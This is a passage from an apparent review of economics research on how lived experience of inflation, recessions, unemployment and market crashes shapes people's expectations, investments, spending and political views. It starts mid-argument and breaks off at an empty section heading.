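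Stable leanings are a problem for a theory in which beliefs change with each new inflation figure. Malmendier and colleagues address this by comparing each member with themselves at different times, which removes the influence of anything fixed, including the member's university and the president who appointed them. The weight on experience in the forecasts stayed almost the same, at 40 per cent, and the result for speeches also held.

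The analysis of votes adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and the party of the president in office when the member was appointed. Adding the school, degree and field of study did not change the result, and the effects were about as strong for members with a doctorate in economics as for those without. Schooling could still matter if it taught some members to react differently to new events, since comparing each member only with themselves would not remove that difference. On this evidence, appointment and schooling may explain why a member leans one way in general, but they do not easily explain why the same member's forecasts change with the inflation that member has lived through.

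### The inflation that began in 2021

In 2021, inflation rose sharply in many countries after decades of low and stable rates. *Aggregate Implications of Heterogeneous Inflation Expectations* (Pedemonte, Toma and Verdugo, 2025), an Inter-American Development Bank study, uses a different American survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, with data from March 2013 to December 2021. Again, people who had lived through more inflation expected more of it, and the study reports similar results in international data.

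Pedemonte and colleagues disagree with Malmendier and Nagel about how past inflation affects expectations. After adjusting for people's inflation histories, Pedemonte's team found no significant difference between age groups in how strongly people responded to new information. In their model, everyone responds to news at the same rate, but each person's forecast is also pulled towards the inflation they have lived through, so generations with different histories make different forecasts.

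The survey is poorly suited to settling this dispute. Respondents take part for at most 12 months, and the data end before inflation had been high for a year. In the simplified example above, a surprise of 5 points lasting a year would raise a 30-year-old's expectation by only about a quarter of a point more than a 60-year-old's, so a real difference in learning rates could easily go unnoticed. Still, the new model helped to predict people's expectations even after the researchers had adjusted for the older model's forecasts, so the age-dependent learning rate is less secure than the finding that experience matters.

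Lived experience can lower inflation expectations as well as raise them. Mostly between December 2022 and February 2023, Salle, Gorodnichenko and Coibion surveyed roughly 10,000 people in the Netherlands about which episodes of rising or falling inflation they remembered (*Lifetime Memories of Inflation*, 2023). People of the same age often remember different episodes, so the researchers could compare memories without simply comparing generations. Those who recalled an earlier fall in inflation expected less inflation in future, but were less certain about it.

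People who already expect low inflation may find it easier to recall a time when inflation fell. To test for cause and effect, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a short forecasting game. Players saw real Dutch inflation figures from a period when inflation was rising, falling or flat, and predicted it year by year. Most players who saw falling or flat inflation strongly revised their expectations, while those who saw rising inflation hardly changed theirs. In follow-up interviews through May 2023, players who had seen falling inflation were more likely to report having lived through a fall in inflation.

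The game shows that a brief exposure can affect what people remember for weeks or months, far short of a lifetime. It also gave players information about the past, so it cannot separate the effect of living through an episode from the effect of learning that it happened. In the laboratory version, which Salle and colleagues ran with students, playing for longer had no additional effect.

It is too early to observe how long the recent inflation will influence people, but the American estimate of θ allows a rough projection. When two years of high inflation have just ended, they carry 22 per cent of the total weight for a 25-year-old and 10 per cent for a 60-year-old. Twenty years later, they carry about 4 per cent for both, so the young react more at first but the difference does not last, as with the crash of 2008.

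If the memory does last, controlling inflation will mean losing more output. *Inflation Stabilization Under Experience Learning* (Uribe, 2025) studies a simple model of an economy in which people's fear of inflation fades gradually after a spike. Because firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect, the central bank has to keep interest rates higher and output lower than normal to hold inflation at its target. The loss is greater when the spike was larger and the memory fades more slowly. Uribe assumes the rate of fading, so the model is not evidence of how long the memory lasts.

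### Inflation memory across generations

Evidence from Germany suggests that high inflation can affect expectations even after the people who lived through it have died. In *The Long-Term Effects of Inflation on Inflation Expectations*, Braggion, von Meyerinck and colleagues (2024) collected local inflation figures for 633 German towns between 1920 and 1924 and matched them with modern surveys. People in the fifth of towns that had the highest inflation in the 1920s now expect 0.7 percentage points more inflation than people in the fifth that had the lowest. That difference equals about 90 per cent of average yearly inflation in the period the surveys cover.

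Very few of today's respondents were alive in the 1920s, so personal experience can't explain the effect. Braggion and colleagues suggest parents passed the lesson to their children and public discussion preserved it. The link is weaker among households with a migration background, whose families are less likely to have lived through the German hyperinflation. In areas where the hyperinflation was worse, politicians now give more speeches about inflation and newspapers publish more articles about it.

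Towns may differ in other lasting ways that affect expectations, so the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as unemployment at the time and compared households within the same county or state. They found no significant link between local inflation in the 1920s and local inflation now, or between inflation in the 1920s and what people expect of house prices, interest rates or stock returns. They found a similar pattern, with weaker statistical support, among Polish households in areas that belonged to Germany in the 1920s. The pattern was strongest where fewer Germans had been expelled after the Second World War.

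Inflation in 1920 and 1922 predicts expectations today, but inflation in 1923, the peak year, does not. Braggion and colleagues link this to psychological research suggesting that people remember the beginning of an event best. The result is about the early years of the inflation rather than of a person's life, so it does not show that childhood experiences have a stronger effect.

The inherited lesson also affects how people react to new events. When the German government cut value-added tax for six months in 2020 and then restored it, households in towns with a worse inflation history raised their inflation expectations more than others did when the tax went back up, but they did not respond more strongly to the cut.

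## Do the years of youth count more than later years?

The estimates for stocks and inflation put most of the weight on recent years, with a smooth decline for earlier ones. Many social psychologists instead hold that people form their basic attitudes in early adulthood and change them only slowly afterwards. The smooth decline better fits the evidence on inflation forecasts and stock ownership, but early adulthood does seem especially important for political values.

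### Smooth decline or a formative window

In the smooth-decline account, the same weighting rule applies throughout life, and an old event loses weight as a person gains more years of experience. The years of youth matter only because they are part of that experience.

On the formative-window account, the years from about 18 to 25 have a distinct influence. Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2009), in *Growing Up in a Recession*, describe the best-known version, the impressionable-years hypothesis, in which core attitudes, beliefs and values form during a period of great mental plasticity in early adulthood and remain largely unchanged afterwards. They also describe two rival hypotheses. The increasing-persistence hypothesis is that people gradually become less responsive as they age, with no sharp cut-off. The lifelong-openness hypothesis is that people keep changing their attitudes as their circumstances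 change.

The impressionable-years hypothesis is that young adults change their attitudes easily and then keep the attitudes they settle on. This is a weaker claim than that there is a critical period, in which poor early input does damage that good input cannot later repair.

In a 1989 article, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested the first claim with two American election surveys. One covered 1,132 adults interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the other covered 1,320 interviewed in 1972, 1974 and 1976. They divided people into eight-year age groups, starting with 18 to 25, and found that political attitudes changed most readily in the youngest group and much less readily in the next.

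Giuliano and Spilimbergo point out that the age groups were fairly small and that Krosnick and Alwin did not adjust for other characteristics. Krosnick and Alwin also could not separate the effect of being young from that of belonging to a particular generation. Each survey followed people for only four years, so it could not show whether they still held at 60 the attitudes they had formed at 20.

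### Why the two accounts are hard to tell apart

A single shock makes up a larger share of a young person's experience than of an older person's. Suppose stocks return 8 per cent every year except one, when they lose 32 per cent. Anna is 20 in the year of the crash and Ben is 60. The table shows their experienced returns under three rules: equal weight on every year, a weighting parameter λ of 1.5 (close to the American estimates for stocks), and a formative window in which each year from 18 to 25 counts three times as much as any other.

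| | Equal weights | λ = 1.5 | Triple weight at 18 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna at 21, just after the crash | 6.0% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Ben at 61, just after the crash | 7.3% | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Anna at 61, forty years later | 7.3% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

Just after the crash, Anna's experienced return has fallen much further than Ben's under every rule. With equal weights, her average falls by 2 points and his by about 0.7, because the crash is one of her 20 years and one of his 60. Someone who surveyed them then might conclude that Anna was at an impressionable age, even though she and Ben follow the same rule.

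The rules differ only when Anna is older. With equal weights, the crash matters as much to her at 61 as it did to Ben at 61. With a λ of 1.5, it has almost no effect on her average. With the formative window, it still lowers her average three times as much as it lowered Ben's. A strong reaction among the young is therefore poor evidence for a formative window unless researchers also measure how much of it remains decades later.

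Even with data that cover decades, researchers cannot vary the age at which something happened while holding both present age and elapsed time fixed. If two people are both 60, and one went through a crash at 20 and the other at 45, the crashes also happened 40 and 15 years ago. Researchers can, however, check whether experiences from around age 20 carry more weight than earlier or later ones in people of many different ages. Elapsed time would not easily explain that pattern, because age 20 is ten years back for a 30-year-old and fifty years back for a 70-year-old.

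The usual weighting rule cannot show such a bulge, because its weights cannot rise and then fall. If the true weights peaked at age 20, the best-fitting curve would depend on the ages of the people in the sample. The peak would look like recency among 30-year-olds and like primacy among 70-year-olds. In a sample of all ages, the two effects could partly cancel out.

Rossmann (2019), in *Does Experience Shape Subjective Expectations?*, applied the rule to Americans' answers to the University of Michigan's consumer survey from 1978 to 2017. He found that people gave more weight to recent years when predicting inflation and unemployment, but almost equal weight to all years when predicting business conditions. People may weight every year equally when they think about business, but extra weight on early adulthood could also make the estimated weights look more equal. Rossmann also had to use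 stock returns as the record of past business conditions, which may not be what his respondents had in mind.

When Malmendier and Nagel tried more flexible weighting curves for stock ownership, they found no extra weight on the years of youth. This is evidence against a large formative window, though a small one might go undetected.

### Recessions and political beliefs

Giuliano and Spilimbergo tested the formative-window account more directly by looking at how old people were when a recession hit. They used data up to 2010 from the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' beliefs since 1972 and also records which of nine regions each person lived in at 16. They counted someone as having lived through a recession if real income per head in that region fell by more than 3.4 per cent in at least one year when the person was between 18 and 25. About a tenth of the yearly regional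 figures since 1929 showed a fall that large.

Regional recessions make it possible to compare people born in the same year. Among people born between 1933 and 1940, for example, those from New England lived through a recession in early adulthood, while those from the Pacific states did not. The researchers adjusted for age, survey year, region at 16 and at the interview, education, income, race and other characteristics. They also allowed beliefs to change with age at a different rate in each region.

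People who had lived through a recession at 18 to 25 leaned further to the left:

- Voters were 4.3 percentage points more likely to have chosen the Democrat in the last presidential election.
- On a seven-point scale of party loyalty, people were 0.18 points closer to the Democrats.
- On a five-point scale of whether the government should help the poor, people were 0.03 points more in favour.
- On a three-point scale, people were 0.02 points more inclined to think that luck matters more than hard work.

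The effects on politics are modest and those on redistribution are very small. The researchers repeated the analysis for recessions at other ages. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, averaged over three measures for each outcome, with standard errors in brackets. Positive numbers mean a shift to the left.

| Age at the recession | Political identity and voting | Views on redistribution and luck |
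|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | 0.00 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.02) |
| 10 to 17 | −0.05 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.02) |
| 18 to 25 | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.03 (0.01) |
| 26 to 33 | 0.11 (0.04) | −0.03 (0.05) |
| 34 to 41 | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.03 (0.05) |
| 42 to 49 | −0.09 (0.05) | 0.11 (0.11) |
| 50 to 57 | −0.16 (0.07) | 0.00 (0.14) |

The political results are hard to reconcile with smooth decline. If recent events counted most, a recession at 38 should influence a 60-year-old more than a recession at 20. In these data, only recessions between the ages of 18 and 33 moved people to the left. Recessions after 50 were associated with a shift to the right, which smooth decline doesn't explain either.

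The age at which this sensitivity ends is less clear. The estimated political effect of a recession is as large at ages 26 to 33 as at 18 to 25, which fits a gradual loss of openness better than a sharp cut-off at 25. But the effect for ages 26 to 33 disappeared when the researchers included recessions at both ages in the same equation.

The results on redistribution are much weaker evidence for a window. The effect at 18 to 25 is 0.03, and the estimates for later ages are too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. The survey also records where people lived at 16 but not where they lived at 40, so the researchers are more likely to assign the wrong recessions to later ages. The results were similar among people who lived in the same region at the interview as at 16, although some of them may have moved away and returned.

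Placebo tests support the view that recessions caused the differences. When the researchers replaced the recessions in each person's region with those of a randomly chosen neighbouring region, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Actual recessions also did not predict beliefs with no obvious link to the economy, such as attitudes to homosexuality.

The effect on political behaviour also fades as people get older, though not completely, while the effect on most views about redistribution shows no such decline. So early adulthood may influence people's politics more than later years do, even though some of that influence fades.

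Two further surveys gave similar results. In 37 countries covered by the World Values Survey, people who had lived through a fall in output of at least 10 per cent between the ages of 18 and 25 were about 0.04 standard deviations further to the left on both kinds of measure. Recessions at ages 26 to 33 again showed some influence on political views, and those at other ages had no systematic effect.

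The other survey followed Americans who finished high school in 1972. In 1986, when they were about 32, those who had lived in states with higher unemployment from age 18 to 25 were more likely to attribute success to luck. Their state's unemployment rate in 1986 made no detectable difference. We would expect the opposite if recent experience counted more, but this result comes from a single generation, and the link with past unemployment was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

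Giuliano and Spilimbergo consider their findings compatible with the idea that people learn from a lifetime of experience, because a recession makes up a larger share of a young person's life. That would explain why Anna reacts more than Ben at first, but not why a recession at 38 has no similar lasting effect.

### The Finnish depression of the 1990s

In *Formative Experiences and Portfolio Choice*, Knüpfer, Rantapuska and Sarvimäki (2017) studied a slump that hit people after the supposedly formative years of youth. Finland's economy shrank by 10 per cent between 1990 and 1993, and unemployment rose from 3 to 16 per cent. The causes were a currency and banking crisis and the sudden collapse of trade with the Soviet Union, which ruined some lines of work and spared others.

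The researchers used official registers on 838,881 people born between 1950 and 1965 who were working at the end of 1990. They divided these people into 817 groups by region and occupation, and measured how much more time each group spent unemployed during the depression than before it. They then used tax records to identify who owned stocks or stock funds in 2005.

Where unemployment had risen by about 4 percentage points more (one standard deviation), workers were 2.8 percentage points less likely to own stocks more than a decade later. This is a large effect relative to the average ownership rate of 22 per cent. Judging by reported capital gains, the groups hit hardest had been no less likely to invest before the depression.

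Some of this effect arises because workers in the groups that suffered most later earned less and owned less. After adjusting for later wealth, income and unemployment, the difference in stock ownership was 1.2 points. This adjustment is imperfect because the depression affected all three.

Knüpfer and colleagues therefore also looked at 84,409 people in secure jobs, such as doctors, teachers and priests. Their own earnings, employment and wealth did not depend on how badly the depression had hit their neighbours. Yet those whose neighbours were hit one standard deviation harder were 0.6 percentage points less likely to own stocks in 2005. Misfortune nearby seems to have put people off investing even when it did not affect their own finances.

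The workers in the main sample were about 25 to 40 when the depression began. If attitudes to financial risk had largely settled by 25, the depression should have had little effect on how most of them invested later. The study is therefore good evidence that experiences well into adult life can have lasting effects on investment. It does not show whether the depression would have had a larger effect at 20, because nobody in the main sample was that young.

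A separate analysis compares people who were 8 to 18 in 1990 by how severely the depression affected their fathers' line of work. Those whose fathers faced worse conditions were less likely to own stocks in 2005. The difference was 1.3 percentage points among those aged 8 to 12 in 1990 and 0.7 points among those aged 13 to 18.

These figures are only weak evidence that childhood matters more than the teenage years. The standard errors in Knüpfer, Rantapuska and Sarvimäki (2016), *Internet Appendix to Formative Experiences and Portfolio Choice*, show that chance could easily account for the difference between the two groups. The estimate for all the children together, 0.4 points, is also lower than either group's, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how the researchers set up the analysis. These children had hardly worked themselves, so the results concern what they picked up from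 their fathers.

### Growing up under communism

After reunification, Germans raised under two economic systems shared the same stock market. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, tested whether the economic growth people had lived through predicts whether they own stocks. It did for those raised in West Germany, with recent growth counting more than earlier growth, but not for those raised in communist East Germany.

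East Germans may have learned from experience in the same way as West Germans, but with too short a relevant record for the effect to be easy to detect. They could learn little about what shares might earn from growth in a planned economy, and they had lived in a market economy only since reunification. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, that a communist upbringing fixed their view of the stock market so that later growth could not change it.

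Malmendier and Hamilton describe related research by Malmendier, Christine Laudenbach and Alexandra Niessen-Ruenzi. East Germans who had lived under communism were much less likely to trust the stock market or invest in it, even decades after reunification. This distrust was strongest among those who had lived fairly well, for instance in one of the regime's showcase cities. Those who had suffered from severe air pollution or religious oppression were much more likely to welcome the market economy.

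This pattern shows that the quality of people's lives under communism mattered as well as where they grew up, but not that their early years mattered most. Someone who was 50 at reunification had spent both their youth and their entire working life under communism. A better test would compare East Germans by their age in 1990. If the years from 18 to 25 are decisive, distrust should drop markedly between those who had already turned 25 and those who had not yet turned 18. If only the share of life spent under communism matters, distrust should decline steadily from older to younger people.

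### Portfolios, forecasts and political values

People's inflation forecasts best fit a pattern in which past experiences gradually count less as time passes. The American estimates put most weight on recent inflation, and so does Rossmann's later analysis. But neither used a weighting rule that could show a peak in early adulthood, so they are stronger evidence against the idea that early experiences always count most than against a modest extra weight on early adulthood.

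The evidence on stock ownership also fits a smooth decline better, because the more flexible curves showed no hump and the Finnish depression had lasting effects on people in their late twenties and thirties. The evidence on political identity and voting fits a formative window that probably closes gradually. For beliefs about luck and redistribution, early adulthood is the only period with a clear effect, but the estimates for other periods are too imprecise to rule out an effect.

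The difference may arise because new inflation figures come out every month and can quickly show that a forecast was wrong, while few events clearly test whether success depends on luck or effort. But it could also come from the methods, since the financial researchers mostly fitted smooth curves, while Giuliano and Spilimbergo divided life into age bands. Applying the same age bands to stock ownership and the same smooth curves to voting would show whether the outcomes really differ.

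The most useful data would cover two regions that went through equally severe slumps 25 years apart. Some 60-year-olds would then have lived through a slump at 20 and others at 45. With a λ of 1.5, the slump at 45 should count more than three times as much as the one at 20. If early adulthood is decisive, the slump at 20 should count for more. Researchers would need to record both investments and political views, and follow the same people into their seventies to see whether the same years of life still counted most.

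## Does lived experience act through beliefs, through tastes for risk, or both?

Lived experience changes what people expect, and this could explain much of its effect on saving and investing. The evidence that it also changes how much people dislike risk is weaker. Some laboratory results fit neither explanation well, because past outcomes swayed participants who already knew the odds.

### Why portfolios alone cannot answer

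Someone who avoids stocks may expect them to do badly, or may dislike risk more than other people do. Lejarraga and colleagues analysed their investment experiment with a standard formula from finance, which also shows why these two reasons are hard to tell apart:

share in stocks = (expected return on stocks − safe return) ÷ (risk aversion × expected variance of stock returns).

Volatility measures how widely returns spread around their average, and variance is the square of volatility. Risk aversion is a number that describes a person's taste for risk. It is higher for people who demand more extra return to bear a given risk.

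Suppose an investor expects stocks to return 7 per cent with a volatility of 20 per cent, can earn 3 per cent safely, and has a risk aversion of 2. The formula puts half of her money in stocks. Any one of these changes would cut her share to about a quarter:

- She now expects stocks to return 5 per cent.
- She now expects a volatility of 28 per cent.
- Her risk aversion doubles to 4.

The first two are changes of belief and the third is a change in taste for risk. A researcher who sees only the investor's portfolio can't tell which has happened, and a crash could cause all three at once.

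Real portfolios are even harder to interpret. *Experiences and Asset Price Dynamics* (Heinke, Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2022) points out that many households leave theirs alone out of inertia. Researchers therefore need to ask people what they expect, or run experiments that control what people know.

### What investors expect from stocks

In their 2011 article, Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had lived through low stock returns also expected lower returns in the future. A change in their taste for risk would not explain this on its own, because disliking risk is no reason to forecast a lower return.

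People's forecasts of stock returns may reflect their tastes for risk as well as their beliefs. A nervous investor, for example, might lower her forecast because she dislikes risk. Adam, Matveev and Nagel tested two versions of this idea in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?* If people subtracted the whole reward for bearing risk, their forecasts would be close to the interest rate on a safe asset, but the forecasts were reliably much higher. If people always leaned towards the worst case, their forecasts would always be too pessimistic, and they were not. It is therefore reasonable to treat the survey answers as beliefs.

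Those beliefs also change with the economy, in a direction that would cost investors money. *From the Horse's Mouth* (Amromin and Sharpe, 2012) uses surveys of household investors that Gallup and the bank UBS ran from 1998 to 2007, along with 22 monthly supplements to the Michigan consumer survey. These investors expected low stock returns in conditions that have usually come before high ones. We would expect this if people extrapolate from recent experience, although the result concerns changes over time, not differences between people with different histories.

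The 2011 result does not show how much of the effect on stockholding comes from pessimism about returns. The data on household holdings came from the Survey of Consumer Finances and the data on expected returns came from Gallup surveys, so the researchers could not check whether people who forecast lower returns also held fewer stocks. Lejarraga and colleagues describe pessimism about returns as a partial explanation. Expected volatility may also matter, and investors' holdings seem to reflect returns from further back than their stated forecasts do.

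### Spending after years of high unemployment

A second approach is to study spending. In *Scarred Consumption*, Malmendier and Shen (2020) examined whether people who have lived through high unemployment spend less, years later, than others with the same income and wealth. Their main data are interviews from 1999 to 2013 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed a sample of American families since 1968. They left out the highest and lowest tenths of incomes, where the survey's income figures are least reliable, leaving 25,578 observations.

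They summarised each person's history as a weighted average of past unemployment, using the same weighting rule as the study of stock returns. They used the unemployment rate in the person's state for the period from two to six years before the interview, and the national rate for earlier years, back to birth. A second index replaced the state rates with a record of whether the head of the household had been out of work. Both indexes left out the most recent year, because people who lose a job often earn less for a while and would spend less for that reason alone.

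The researchers compared each household's spending at different dates, adjusting for present and past income, wealth, current unemployment, family size, age, state and year. A lifelong habit of thrift could not explain their results, because it would lower a household's spending equally at every date.

Three people's experiences during the recession that began in 2007 illustrate the method. The first was born in 1948 and lived in Pennsylvania. Between 2007 and 2013, the average unemployment this person had lived through rose by 0.25 percentage points, and spending per family member fell by 7 per cent. For the second, also born in 1948 but living in Alabama, the figures were 0.41 points and 13 per cent. For the third, born in 1975 and also living in Alabama, they were 0.74 points and 21 per cent. Three households are too few to establish a pattern, but the full sample shows the same one. The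 table shows how much less a household spent in a year when its unemployment history was worse by one standard deviation, a typical difference between observations.

| Unemployment history | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| State and national unemployment | 1.74% ($1,099) | 1.78% ($1,127) |
| Own unemployment | 0.83% ($520) | 0.97% ($609) |

The estimates for people's own unemployment are less certain than those for state and national unemployment. Malmendier and Shen found similar effects in two other sets of American spending data, and both among households with little ready money and among those with more. They also found that people with worse experiences of unemployment used more coupons and bought cheaper versions of the same goods. Households at the 90th percentile of experienced unemployment bought 9 per cent more sale items than those at the 10th.

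The researchers chose the two values of λ in advance. For a 50-year-old, the first twenty years of life receive 18 per cent of the weight when λ is 1 and 3 per cent when it is 3. The results hardly differ between the two values, so they give no reason to think that unemployment in childhood or youth matters more than unemployment later.

### Gloomy forecasts or a taste for saving

To test whether beliefs had changed, Malmendier and Shen used about 200,000 answers that Americans gave to the Michigan survey between 1953 and 2019. People at the 90th percentile of experienced unemployment were about 2 percentage points more likely than those at the 10th to expect to be worse off in a year. They were also about 7 points more likely to say it was a bad time to buy major household items.

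The second question is useful because it is about people in general. Someone with money problems the survey missed might expect a hard year for herself, but those problems would not directly make it a bad time for others to buy a refrigerator. The researchers also adjusted for income, the current unemployment rate and the year of the interview.

The pessimism seems mostly unjustified. In the family panel, a worse unemployment history did not reliably predict lower income over the following ten years. For state and national unemployment, the estimates suggest that income two to six years later was unlikely to have fallen as much as spending, but the ten-year estimate is too imprecise to support the same conclusion. Unemployment history was also not strongly linked to how much income varied, so the extra caution does not look like a sensible response to a less secure income.

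People who spend less without earning less should grow richer, and these households did. One standard deviation more experienced unemployment was associated with about 0.7 per cent, or $1,400, more wealth ten years later. For people's own unemployment, the increase was 1.1 per cent, or $2,300. This is evidence against the idea that the households spent less because they had hidden money troubles. But it doesn't show whether beliefs or tastes led them to save, because someone who saves out of a new dislike of risk also grows richer.

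Malmendier and Shen then simulated two kinds of consumer, who differ only in how they estimate the chance of losing a job. One kind uses all available data, and the other relies on their own working history. Neither kind can borrow, and losing a job can also mean losing a well-paid match with an employer, so the model allows for ordinary financial damage from job loss.

Among simulated consumers who used all the data, those with more past unemployment tended to spend more than others with the same income. Someone who earns as much as her neighbour despite a worse work history probably has better long-run earning power, so she can afford to spend more. Only the simulated consumers who relied on their own histories spent less after more unemployment, as the real households did.

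The simulation is good evidence that a change in beliefs would be enough to produce the fall in spending. It is not evidence against a change in tastes, because Malmendier and Shen gave every simulated consumer the same fixed tastes. They did directly test habit formation, in which people get used to a level of spending and feel worse off if they fall below it. A household that cut back in a slump might then stay frugal because it had become used to spending less. The effect of unemployment remained after they adjusted for earlier spending. They accept that tastes could change in many other ways, and that no test can rule them all out.

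The change in beliefs is also small enough to leave some room for another cause. For each additional percentage point in the average unemployment a person has lived through, the panel estimates imply about 6.7 per cent less spending, while the Michigan estimates imply that about 2 more people in every 100 expect to be worse off. If those two people accounted for the whole reduction, each would have to cut more than three times their entire budget. So the pessimism must also affect people who still answer "about the same", or extend beyond the coming year, or something besides beliefs must also reduce spending. The survey question allows only three answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

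The journal version, *Scarred Consumption* (Malmendier and Shen, 2024), reports the same combination of lasting pessimism, lower spending and greater wealth.

### Crashes in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can decide at random who lives through a crash. Safford, Sundali and Guerrero (2018) found in *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference?* that participants who experienced a great crash held on average 6 per cent less of their assets in stocks than those who did not, after adjusting for gender and other factors. Lejarraga and colleagues found a similar difference of 4.5 points with Spanish stock prices, but it could have been due to chance. As with real portfolios, though, lower stockholding could reflect either beliefs or tastes for risk.

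Lejarraga and colleagues then tested whether participants who had invested through the simulated crash were cautious because their losses had left them with smaller portfolios. In a third experiment, they gave 150 new participants starting portfolios that matched those of people in the first experiment. Newcomers who had missed the crash but started with the same money as people who had been through it held 27.5 per cent in stocks, compared with 22.4 per cent for the earlier participants who had lived through it. The difference of 5.1 points is no smaller than before, so lost money does not seem to explain it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval again includes zero.

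Matching the portfolios had a larger effect on the gap between people who had invested and people who had studied a graph. The graph readers held 13 points more in stocks in the first experiment and 5.3 points more (interval 2 to 9) in the third. Wealth may therefore explain part of the original gap, although some of the participants differed between the two experiments.

The researchers also fitted the portfolio formula to each person's choices in the first experiment. They calculated the returns and variance that a person would expect from the prices he or she had seen, allowing for extra weight on recent or early months, and then found the level of risk aversion that best matched the choices. The two comparisons gave different answers:

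- People who had lived through the crash expected a more volatile market than those who had missed it. Their expected returns were similar, and their estimated risk aversion was if anything lower, so a change of taste would have made them hold more stocks.
- People who learned by investing had higher estimated risk aversion than people who learned from a graph. Their expected returns and variance were about the same.

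On this analysis, the crash affected risk-taking through beliefs, while following the market month by month made participants more averse to risk. But participants never stated their expectations. If watching the market made them more pessimistic than the formula assumed, the researchers would have counted the extra pessimism as risk aversion. They also couldn't get reliable estimates for the experiment with an early boom, so its larger effect remains unexplained.

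Direct experience can lead people to take more risk. Lejarraga and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, in which participants watched many simulated outcomes of an investment before deciding how much to put into it. They judged the risk more accurately than people who had only read a description, and they took more of it. Unlike the investors in the Spanish market, they had no money at stake while they watched. Their choices suggest that seeing outcomes one at a time does not always strengthen people's dislike of risk.

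### Past outcomes when the odds are known

In most of these experiments, a participant who reacts to past returns may be learning something useful about the market. Heinke and colleagues designed an investment task in which there was nothing to learn. In each of 30 separate rounds, participants began with the same shares and cash and stated how many shares they wanted to hold at each of several prices. The experimenter then drew a numbered ball to set the price and threw a six-sided die to set what each share paid.

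Gains and losses did not carry over, so nobody started a round richer or poorer because of the last one. One group knew every possible payout from the start, and another had to learn them by playing. For the informed group, a bad throw gave no information about the next one.

Both groups nevertheless wanted more shares after high payouts and fewer after low ones, with recent rounds mattering most. The reaction was stronger in the group that had to discover the payouts. In a fitted model where people adjust a running estimate of a share's value, the average learning rate was 0.10 without full information and 0.11 with it. An informed participant who relied only on the known odds would have had a learning rate of zero. At a rate of 0.11, a payout loses half its influence after about six rounds, so its effect can last for a while, but the earliest rounds get no extra weight.

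This behaviour is hard to explain as an ordinary change of belief, because the participants had been told the odds and could see the die, though they may still have believed in lucky streaks. Their taste for risk could also have changed, if a low payout made them nervous for the next few rounds. The model is no evidence against this, because it assumes that people care only about the average payout, so their risk aversion can't change. Or participants may have had a cached value for the shares, which they adjusted after each payout regardless of what they knew about the die.

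Full information sometimes removes the effect. In *Why so Negative?*, Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2019) had participants forecast prices in a rising or falling market and then make a separate investment. According to Heinke and colleagues, the earlier experience had no effect when participants had full information about the investment. Heinke and colleagues suggest that their own results differed because their participants repeated the same decision throughout. People may carry over the value of a familiar choice more readily than a general impression of the market.

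Field studies tend to support the idea that a personal stake matters. Heinke and colleagues cite work by Andersen, Hanspal and Nielsen and by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, among others, as evidence that returns have a larger effect on whether people own stocks when people earn those returns themselves than when they see them as statistics. But outside the laboratory, earned returns also make people richer or poorer and may teach them how good they are at investing, so the findings do not isolate a change in either beliefs or tastes.

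### How stable are tastes for risk?

If slumps made people dislike risk in general, we would expect them to take less risk even in choices that have nothing to do with their forecasts for the economy. A well-known 2015 experiment by Cohn and colleagues seemed to show this. They used pictures to remind financial professionals of a boom or a bust, and those reminded of a bust took less risk. But as Heinke and colleagues note, König-Kersting and Trautmann could not reproduce the result with students, nor could Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano with people recruited online. The effect might still exist among professionals, who have more experience of real busts, but the failed replications make it a poor basis for claims about the general public.

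Evidence from the 2008 crisis also suggests that beliefs play a large part. In a study described by Lejarraga and colleagues, Weber, Weber and Nosić surveyed British online investors at the height of the crisis. The investors cut their risky investments in line with their expectations of lower returns and higher risk. If these expectations explain the cuts, there is less reason to think that the investors' tastes for risk changed too. The survey cannot show what happened to those tastes in the years after the crisis.

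The American household surveys include a more direct measure of taste for risk, the question about willingness to take financial risk, though people's expectations may still affect their answers. The link between those answers and experienced stock returns was also the least secure of the four household results.

People's responses to stock and bond returns are further evidence against a general change in taste for risk. If poor bond returns made people dislike risk, they should also have avoided stocks, which are riskier than bonds. American households showed no sign of this, so a change in beliefs about each kind of asset explains their behavior more easily. In Europe, bond returns did predict stock ownership, so a broader change in taste remains possible there.

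### Which outcomes need a change of taste?

Experience can change inflation forecasts, including those of Federal Reserve policymakers, without changing tastes for risk, because forecasts are beliefs. The lower spending that follows high unemployment does not require a change in tastes either, since a mistaken fear of losing one's job or income could lead people to spend less. It is uncertain whether that fear is strong enough to account for the whole reduction.

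For stock ownership, beliefs about returns probably explain part of the effect, and beliefs about volatility may explain more. A change in taste for risk could account for the rest, but so could inertia or beliefs the surveys did not ask about. To measure each part, researchers would need to record the same people's forecasts, perceived risks and holdings over many years, and test how they choose between gambles with known odds.

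Among the household results, people's stated refusal to take any financial risk is the hardest to explain without a change in their taste for risk, but that result failed two of its main tests. The greater caution of people who learned by investing could also reflect a change in taste, but the estimate of their risk aversion depends on what the researchers assumed about their beliefs.

The reactions to known odds are the hardest to attribute to either beliefs or tastes, because neither the odds nor the participants' wealth changed from round to round. Bargain-hunting after a slump may be hard to classify too. A shopper who learned to look for sales when money was short may keep doing so simply because it has worked for her, even if she doesn't fear another slump or dislike risk more than before.

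## Why does later evidence fail to erase an old lesson?

An old lesson can survive later evidence in at least three ways. People may give each new observation less weight than the one before, though the estimates for American households suggest that this falling learning rate slows correction without preventing it. People may also avoid the situations that would prove the lesson wrong, which can prevent correction altogether. Finally, a reminder may bring the lesson back after it has faded, which can partly undo the correction.

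### A falling learning rate

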